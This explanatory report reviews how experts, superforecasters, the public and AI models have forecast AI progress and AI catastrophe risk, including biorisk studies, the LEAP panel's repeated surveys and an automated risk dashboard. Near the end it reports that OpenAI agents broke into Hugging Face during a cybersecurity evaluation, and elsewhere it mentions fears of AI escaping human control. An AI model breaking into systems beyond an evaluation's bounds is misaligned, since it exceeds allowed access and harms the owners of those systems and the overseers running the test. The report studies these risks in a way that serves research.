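The tournament's AI experts may have known something about language models that superforecasters did not, or they may have been as optimistic about technology in their own field as the climate experts were, and luckier. Experts who generally expect rapid progress in their field will seem well informed whenever progress is rapid. But two climate questions are too few to establish that experts generally have this optimism, and because the climate experts were mostly different people, their errors are weak evidence against the AI experts' knowledge.

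All four AI questions measured capability, which is a larger difficulty because most people who gave low estimates of extinction did not base them mainly on AI being weak. The skeptics in the 2023 study were as confident as the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and they gave AI twice the concerned group's probability of solving a famous mathematical problem before 2030. If the solution that OpenAI announced meets that question's terms, the skeptics forecast this advance better than the concerned group did.

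If the superforecasters accepted that AI is progressing faster than they had forecast, their estimates of extinction risk would still rise somewhat. In the survey that followed the tournament, their median for human extinction from any cause was 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. So even if they all came to expect AGI within a few decades, their median for AI extinction would probably stay below the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption.

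Forecasters who expected slow AI progress have also been right about some things. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. In the AI Digest survey, people who were unusually excited or alarmed about AI did well at predicting benchmark scores one year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. They also underestimated revenue. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

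Some of the tournament questions that resolve in 2030 are about AI's effects rather than its test scores. Two of these cover labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services. Another is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for early work on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that would be much stronger evidence for the experts' views than another high test score, although it would not show that AGI was dangerous.

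### Biological risk, where the two groups agreed

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers when asked how AI, including large language models (LLMs), might help people cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. More than half of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had doctorates. Both groups estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

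The median expert put this at 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test on troubleshooting experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports similar results for the superforecasters. Superforecasters therefore take some claims of AI danger seriously, since they accepted that one advance in AI could make a deadly epidemic several times more likely.

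Several things could explain why the groups agreed here but not about extinction. The forecast was for 2028 instead of 2100. To count, the epidemic had to kill only about one eight-thousandth as many people as an AI catastrophe. It also had to result from people misusing AI or making a mistake with it, while the widest disagreement in 2023 was over AI that causes extinction without any human intending it. The study had no questions that would distinguish between these explanations.

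Both groups also expected AI to acquire the ability later than it did. Most participants did not expect it to match the top virologists until after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had done so by April 2025. The model had probably also passed another of the study's thresholds, on long written answers about creating biological threats.

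The participants thought precautions would greatly reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With stronger safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

A later experiment showed that a written test may be a poor measure of danger. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and some, chosen at random, could also use language models. The models dated from the summer of 2025, a few months after o3 had matched the virologists, and Active Site had arranged for some of the models to run without their biological safeguards. Among the novices with language models, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared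 with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted before they saw this result.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
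| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. This time nearly everyone overestimated AI, and the superforecasters came closest. The people who knew the laboratory work best were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them noisy, but the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of random redraws of the sample. The superforecasters' caution had made their benchmark forecasts less accurate, but it helped them on this question about what people can do with AI in a real laboratory.

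Accuracy again had little connection with beliefs about risk. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The 15 forecasters who had best predicted the experiment gave 0.18%. The experts in the first study had said their estimate would be about 1.5% if an AI passed the virology test, which o3 had already done by then. The two surveys asked different people about slightly different outcomes, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the experts failed to change their estimates as they said they would. But it is a reason to be cautious about what people say they would believe after a future advance.

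Of the 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers about how a repeat of the experiment might change the risk were also much closer together than before. Parry and colleagues attribute this to both the result and the chance to see other people's forecasts. Seeing other people's forecasts had done little to narrow the gap between the two groups in 2022, when there was no experiment to discuss.

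## 2025 to 2026: a repeated panel and its rising expectations of AI

Questioning the laboratory forecasters again after they had seen the result showed the benefit of surveying the same people twice. The Forecasting Research Institute does this on a larger scale with LEAP, its standing panel. It launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to continue the monthly surveys for at least three years. In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first survey and found that both experts and superforecasters now expected AI to have a larger effect on society. The superforecasters' expectations had risen more, narrowing the gap between the two groups.

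### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, each of whom had completed at least one of the first three surveys. They were 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

For the tournament, the institute circulated an invitation and picked its experts from the applicants. For LEAP, it started with lists of people policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited AI researchers, leading economists, contributors to the largest AI models and staff at policy institutes. It also accepted recommendations from people it had invited.

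Recruiting from lists makes it harder for an unusually worried or enthusiastic minority to fill the panel, but the people on the lists could still decline. The lists grew to about 4,000 people, of whom only 280 (7%) completed a survey. The other experts presumably came through recommendations and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. Of the experts who responded to the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those on the original lists. Employees of the top AI laboratories were underrepresented, making up 8% of respondents and 18% of the original lists.

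To correct for these differences, the institute gave less weight to answers from overrepresented groups, so that the sample resembled the original lists in age, education, field and several other respects. This hardly changed the results, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as willingness to spend an evening each month on forecasts.

LEAP's experts probably have weaker ties to effective altruism than the tournament's experts, 42% of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup. The 28% figure uses a broad definition of ties, which includes working on AI safety or having an employer funded by the movement.

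The superforecasters came from a list kept by Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The institute invited 67 and 60 took part, so refusals can't have affected that group much. They spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year and superforecasters up to $1,000, and both can win prizes for accuracy.

Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and members write down their reasons. Unlike participants in 2022 and 2023, they don't work in teams or debate an opponent. Changes in their answers are therefore more likely to come from news about AI, further thought or the panel's published results than from an opponent's good argument.

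The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, then by 4% from the second to the third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Superforecasters were again the most likely to stay in the panel.

### Broad agreement about progress

The institute published the first three waves in November 2025. On forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress, superforecasters did not differ statistically from experts 69% of the time. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%.

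The first two pairs of medians in the table are from the early waves, and the other two are from the fourth wave, which ran in November and December 2025.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% |
| Global capacity of very large data centres, 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts |
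| Share of new hires at top technology companies with a year's experience or less, 2040 | 7.8% | 10% |

Driverless trips made up about 0.27% of the US total in late 2024, so even the superforecasters expected a thirtyfold increase. Drug discovery was the only subject in the first three waves on which the superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts did.

The 69% figure somewhat overstates the agreement. With only about 60 superforecasters, the institute would miss many small differences. The forecasts also overlapped, because participants often answered the same question for several dates and gave low, middle and high estimates for each. A single disagreement about driverless cars or agreement about mathematics could therefore count several times.

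Even so, the experts disagreed with one another far more than the typical expert disagreed with the typical superforecaster. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least a 50% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, while another quarter gave it 10% or less. Their professions did not explain the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of fields on each forecast and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than the 20 or so that chance would produce. Economists were not noticeably more doubtful about AI than people in the industry.

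Superforecasters' predictions also varied widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a quarter of them expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. People could also make the same forecast for opposite reasons. Some forecasters saw AI companies' high valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let these companies earn enormous revenue without hiring many more employees.

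### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The first survey also described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030 in terms of what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people used it that way.

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can review scientific literature as well as a good doctoral student and complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Household robots can load a dishwasher, but slowly and with occasional help.
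- **Moderate progress:** AI can complete nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and draft novels that publishers would release after ordinary editing. Cars can drive themselves anywhere a person could drive.
- **Rapid progress:** AI matches or surpasses the best people. It can compress years of research into months or even days, write prize-winning novels and run companies as well as very competent chief executives. Robots do housework faster than most people, including any plumbing repairs.

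The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers on an online forum pointed out two mistakes in this description. One was that it treated the figures as the chances of everything in each scenario coming true, when the survey had asked which scenario would be the best match. Someone who expected AI to improve even less than the slow scenario describes would still have to favour that scenario.

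The second mistake was more serious, because the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The expected share of members choosing "rapid" can be far from the probability of rapid progress, just as a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

A forecaster's best prediction of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can differ from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose they think rapid progress is 20% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. If the penalty is the squared error, their best answer is the average share they should expect, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. If the penalty is the absolute error, their best answer is 10%, the more likely of the two results.

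Participants may not all have answered the same question, either. The scenarios took up several pages, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. The reported averages probably mix predictions about the panel with people's own probabilities for each scenario.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both its report and its public announcement within about a month. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The research team defended the question's format because forecasters can be scored and rewarded for predicting a future vote, but not for giving a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. The team also said the mistake did not affect the report's main findings, which is fair because those findings rest mostly on questions about measurable things such as test scores and electricity use.

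Comparisons between the groups are still informative. Superforecasters expected 14% of the panel to choose "rapid," while experts expected 23% and the public 26%. Unless one group misread the question much more often than the others, superforecasters were the least inclined to expect rapid progress. But the 23% should not be read as the experts' probability of AI that surpasses the best humans by 2030.

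The forum critic who first raised the problem also objected that the slow scenario included too much progress, and put the chance that AI would reach it by 2030 well below one in 1,000. A member of the research team replied that some participants thought AI had already reached it. People who read the description differently may mean different things by the same answer.

The fifth wave, published in February 2026, asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment again objected to the institute's summary. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), its response, rejects the word "bullish" for the superforecasters' answers and says the full report was more nuanced than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment has an interest in how people compare superforecasters with AI, but its advice to read the full report is sound,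 given the trouble with the three scenarios.

### The question asked twice

The best evidence that LEAP's members have changed their minds comes from a question about how much AI will affect society by the end of 2040. It uses the technological Richter scale, which the writer Nate Silver modeled on the earthquake scale. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents an impact several times larger than the one below. It has ten levels, but the survey offered only Levels 5 to 10, and participants divided 100% probability among them.

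The Forecasting Research Institute first asked this question in summer 2025 and asked it again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The table gives the average answers from the second round, taken from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first row is 100% minus the sum of the other three.

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
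| Levels 5 to 7: from a leading brand of windscreen wiper up to credit cards and social media | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8: a technology of the century, such as electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9: a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10: an event that alters the planet's fate, such as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The two groups' answers were almost identical. To find out whether people had changed their minds, the institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had responded both times. It calculated each person's expected level by multiplying each level by the probability they gave it and adding the results.

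| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Difference between the groups | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The difference between superforecasters and experts fell by about half. An average would rise by 0.20 if every expert moved 20 percentage points of probability from Level 7 to Level 8, so the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 is substantial. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so it fell further behind both groups.

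Among the experts who answered twice, the share who considered Level 8 most likely rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from Level 7 (38%) to Level 8 (43%) over the same period.

About 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If these percentages describe the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people rose that much and about 29 fell that much. Some of these moves may not reflect a change of mind, because the levels are vague and someone who has forgotten their first answer could easily give a different one nine months later.

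Random variation of this kind mostly cancels out in an average, but less so in a small group. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, the 74% that fall within one level imply a standard deviation of about 0.9. The 264 people can include at most 60 superforecasters. With about 55 superforecasters and 209 experts, the narrowing of 0.19 would have a standard error of about 0.14, so chance could plausibly account for it. The rise within each group is about three times its standard error, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

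People who left the panel may also have changed their minds differently from those who stayed. The 264 are about two-thirds as many as the 399 experts and superforecasters who had taken part in the first three waves. The institute also paid nothing for accuracy on this question, because it considers the question too subjective ever to score. It offered $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

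### Why people gave high or low answers

The institute's summary of the 2026 survey does not quote anyone's reasons for changing or keeping their answers. The best guide to those reasons is the explanations participants wrote for their original answers in 2025. They show which beliefs new evidence could have changed.

People who expected a very large impact often argued that AI is unlike any earlier invention because it could extend human intelligence and then surpass it. They expected AI to speed up its own progress by helping to improve itself. Many thought AI had already reached Level 7, since doctors, programmers and writers were using it every day. Some of them argued that slow, steady progress would be enough to reach Level 8 by 2040, because society had yet to use much of what existing systems could do.

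People with lower estimates put more weight on bottlenecks. One expert argued that a faster economy would expose thousands of slow steps that AI couldn't speed up, just as a delay in the Suez Canal would become far more expensive if world shipping suddenly grew. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, or noted that computers took about 25 years to change society. One participant doubted that ordinary people would get much from AI beyond better games, cheaper goods and perhaps a robot to clean the house. Another described current AI as a powerful search engine for what people had already written.

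AI improved quickly between the two surveys, which should have raised the estimates of people who had doubted it would. This may be why superforecasters' estimates moved further, since they had expected slower progress. But people who already expected AI to become very capable, and expected bottlenecks such as power stations, regulation and company reorganisation to delay its effects for years, had little reason to change their answers because of better test scores. That could help explain why three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level, but this is only a guess without their written reasons.

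### Forecasts of AGI and longer tasks

On several other questions in the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts. One was about AGI, which the survey defined as AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th percentile of human workers on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

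Participants estimated the chance that a majority of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. The median estimate was 80% in both groups. Assuming this happened before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. That three-year difference is small compared with the range in the experts' median forecasts, which, on the same assumption, gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

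The 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. An 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, gives a 40% chance by 2050. Combining two medians this way is rough, but it suggests that the typical expert gave AGI less than even odds of arriving by 2050.

These figures are not an update of the superforecasters' 13% estimate for AGI by 2070, from the survey after the 2022 tournament, because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and the respondents were not necessarily the same people.

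The second question used METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a task would take a human expert. Participants predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

The two groups gave almost the same forecasts on the shorter-term version of the question. Experts expected AI to manage tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage tasks of just over three hours.

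The superforecasters' lead on both questions was small and came from a single survey wave. But it is a noticeable change from 2022, when the tournament's superforecasters expected a highly capable AI system 14 years later than its AI experts did.

### A large impact is not a catastrophe

The technological Richter scale measures how much AI will change society, not whether the change will be good or bad. Human extinction would surely count as an event that alters the planet's fate, but the end of most diseases might too. A superforecaster who moved from Level 7 to Level 8 came to expect AI to be more like electricity than like credit cards, but that change is very weak evidence about their estimate of extinction risk.

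Most of the panel's forecasters seem to have expected AI to do more good than harm. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. Still, about 68% of experts and 51% of superforecasters thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

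In a later wave, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute used the progress scenarios to ask about possible benefits. Experts forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it was slow. The institute asked about catastrophe separately in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the median expert thought a catastrophe was unlikely this century even if progress was rapid.

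Two people can give similar chances of a Level 10 impact from AI and still differ severalfold on extinction risk. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster give their groups' average chances of such an impact, 11% and 8.5%, and both believe that AI could cause extinction only in a world with that impact. If the expert thinks one in four such worlds would end in extinction and the superforecaster thinks one in 20 would, their overall estimates of extinction risk are about 2.8% and 0.4%, close to the tournament's medians of 3% and 0.38%.

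## Mid-2026: new estimates of an AI catastrophe

In LEAP's ninth survey, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely an AI catastrophe was. The technological Richter scale could not show how much harm the panel's members expected from AI, but this question was directly about harm. Participants also gave estimates under each of the slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 described in the panel's first survey.

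### The experts' estimates

The table gives the medians for LEAP's experts. The first row, which is not conditional on the speed of progress, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), an article that compares the panel with AI models.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
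| Slow progress by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it is more than twelvefold, though that ratio depends on a median of only 0.08%. A catastrophe means at least 800 million deaths, so a rise in probability from 2% to 10% adds at least 64 million expected deaths.

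Between 2050 and 2100, the experts' median estimate of the risk rises by five percentage points in the rapid scenario but by only one in the slow scenario. The risk in the slow scenario therefore doesn't catch up later in the century, as would be expected if slow progress before 2030 merely postponed the danger. The experts seem to believe either that slow progress would continue after 2030 or that societies would make good use of the extra time.

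Some of the fivefold difference could come from conditions that accompany rapid AI progress rather than from speed itself, so these figures do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains the problem with an election. Forecasters might correctly expect a weak economy if the Democrats win, but only because a weak economy had already turned voters against the Republicans. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress by 2030 may also be one where companies are racing each other and governments have decided not to interfere.

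The institute also asked superforecasters the catastrophe questions, but its summary of the survey gives only the experts' medians. Its later comparison with AI models leaves out the superforecasters too, so neither publication shows whether the two groups still disagree about an AI catastrophe, or by how much. The superforecasters' answers to the survey's other questions don't show this either, because people can agree on those and still disagree about catastrophe.

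### Agreement about smaller disasters

One of those other questions was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The institute does not report whether the eight-point difference between experts and superforecasters is statistically significant.

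Both groups saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035. Combining these answers with the medians above gives about a 31% chance by 2035 for the typical expert and 35% for the typical superforecaster.

Participants most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. An event that causes $100 billion in damage counts even if nobody dies. That is a high bar for a single cyberattack, given that Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from all cybercrime to the FBI in 2025.

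A superforecaster can think such an event more likely than not and still consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely. A catastrophe's death toll is about 16 million times 50, which is a little more than seven tenfold increases. Suppose two forecasters both give a 70% chance to an event that kills at least 50 people. If one thinks each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event 30% less likely, their estimate for a catastrophe is about 5%. If the other thinks each increase makes it half as likely, their estimate is about 0.5%, a tenth of the first forecaster's.

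Many people who worry about AI would reject the assumption of a steady decline. They fear an AI that escapes human control, which might kill billions of people or nobody. On that view, we can learn little about the chance of a catastrophe from small accidents.

Experts' estimates also depend on the threshold for a catastrophe. *Prioritizing risks from AI* describes a survey of 272 AI experts who saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes if business continued as usual. LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance for this century. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, whereas LEAP required about 800 times as many deaths.

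### Warnings, time to adapt and other dangers

LEAP's members again wrote down their reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before that could happen.

That argument depends on the warnings arriving in time and governments acting on them. On the second condition, the median expert and the median superforecaster in the same survey both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Since they gave only about a 31% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035, they apparently expected a government to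 step in before such a disaster forced it to.

Participants who expected early restrictions noted that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and took this as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough to justify restrictions. They also mentioned powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than the release of models.

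On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as a restriction under the question's terms because Anthropic had already released both models. It supports the view that governments can act quickly, but limiting who may use a model is far less than protecting against a catastrophe would require.

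Experts expected faster progress to have a much smaller effect on more familiar harms. Their median forecast for losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion if progress was slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it was rapid. Participants with high forecasts argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, who have to protect old computer systems and people who are easy to fool. Experts also gave about a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This could be terrible and still fall far short of the definition of an AI catastrophe. Participants who feared it expected AI to make surveillance, censorship and repression more effective.

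The survey also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the median estimate for 2100 was 15%. The institute calculated what share of each person's estimate came from AI. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

These shares imply roughly the same risk from other causes in the rapid and slow scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points, leaving 5 for nuclear war, natural pandemics and everything else. In the slow scenario, the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, which implies a total of nearly 7% and again leaves about 5 points. So experts do not seem to expect rapid progress to make people much safer from other dangers, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. This calculation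 mixes medians from different questions, so it could easily hide a small effect.

Participants who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who attributed a smaller share to AI thought other dangers were substantial on their own. Part of this disagreement may be about how to assign blame. If a military AI misread a radar signal and a president then ordered a nuclear strike, one forecaster might call the war an AI catastrophe, while another might blame the president or the existence of nuclear weapons. These forecasters could attribute different shares of the risk to AI even if they agreed on the chance of such a war.

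### After the survey closed

All these answers predate the AI agent incidents of July 2026. In one incident, which METR investigated in August, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some skeptics in the 2023 study said that a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would influence them more than theory, so it would be useful to know whether the July incidents changed anyone's estimate.

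LEAP's next survey was about the benefits of AI, and the institute does not appear to have published a repeat of the catastrophe questions by early December. With only the ninth survey's answers, we can't tell whether experts' or superforecasters' estimates of an AI catastrophe are rising or falling. The Richter-scale question did show this for AI's impact, because it was repeated.

### Forecasts made by AI models

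In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing more frequent estimates made by AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is an online dashboard with new forecasts every week. Each model searches the web, chooses which sources to read, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.

The institute uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with only one from each family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the median of their answers, which is the average of the middle two. The table compares the 10 September forecasts with those of LEAP's experts.

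| Outcome | By | AI models | LEAP's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' estimates are higher than the experts' in every row, and nearly all of the difference comes from the AI figures. Subtracting those figures from the totals leaves 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the experts by 2050, and 6.7 for the models and 5 for the experts by 2100.

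The models' forecasts also imply that the danger will grow quickly from a very low level. The forecast chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The longer-term figure averages about 0.11% a year, roughly ten times the 12-month figure.

For 2050, the four answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore gave more than twice the experts' median, while Opus 5 gave slightly less than it. With only four models, replacing one could move the headline figure by a percentage point or more, even if nothing had changed in the world.

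The dates also differ, because the experts answered before July's incidents and the models were queried afterwards, with the news available to them. The wording of the two questions was similar but not identical. A fair comparison would require putting the same question to people and models in the same week.

AI models may also be repeating what people have already written. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question set no deadline, and the models had no web access. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median was 5%, and the middle 90%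 ranged from 0% to 70%.

The models probably did not reach their answers independently, which makes their close agreement less impressive. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including published estimates of AI risk, and then adjust how the models respond. Averaging 241 models may therefore provide little more information than averaging a few. AIRO's four models come from only two companies, and they can look up expert forecasts during their research.

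More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates in Kauk's study. The typical answer rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. AIRO selects the most capable models, so it may also be selecting for higher estimates. Perhaps such models assess the danger more accurately, or perhaps their developers trained them on more discussion of AI risk. Extra reasoning time hardly changed the models' best estimates, but it raised the upper end of their plausible ranges.

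### Short-term accuracy and distant risks

The Forecasting Research Institute takes AI forecasts seriously mainly because they have become accurate on ordinary questions. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the ForecastBench test. This was earlier than superforecasters had expected. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat them in 2028, according to a passage from the institute's February summary quoted by Good Judgment.

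Some of the test's questions are about events in the news and come from prediction sites. Software generates the others from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. AI has an advantage on the generated questions because it can quickly look up past values and work out how often they change. The comparison with people is also somewhat out of date, because superforecasters last answered the test's questions in 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how well they would do now, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

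*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs answered the same questions. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. A year earlier they had won by about 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every program.

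Most of the best AI forecasters are specialised systems that break a question into parts and combine the answers of several models. AIRO's models are general-purpose, though they also do their own research. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. This is a minor objection to AIRO, since general-purpose models will probably catch up soon.

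The much larger problem is that the dashboard's questions are very different from the ones AI has answered well. A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, whereas the end of 2050 was more than 24 years away when AIRO launched. A model estimating next month's share prices can draw on thousands of past months, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. To estimate the risk of one, it has to rely on arguments about what goals future AI will have and how people will respond, and experts and superforecasters remained far apart after considering those same arguments.

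In the 2025 scoring of the tournament, participants' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of risk by 2100, and the same may be true of AI models.

Like people, AI forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, a few months before OpenAI announced its solution. Forecasters who misjudge how fast AI will improve may also misjudge when it could become dangerous.

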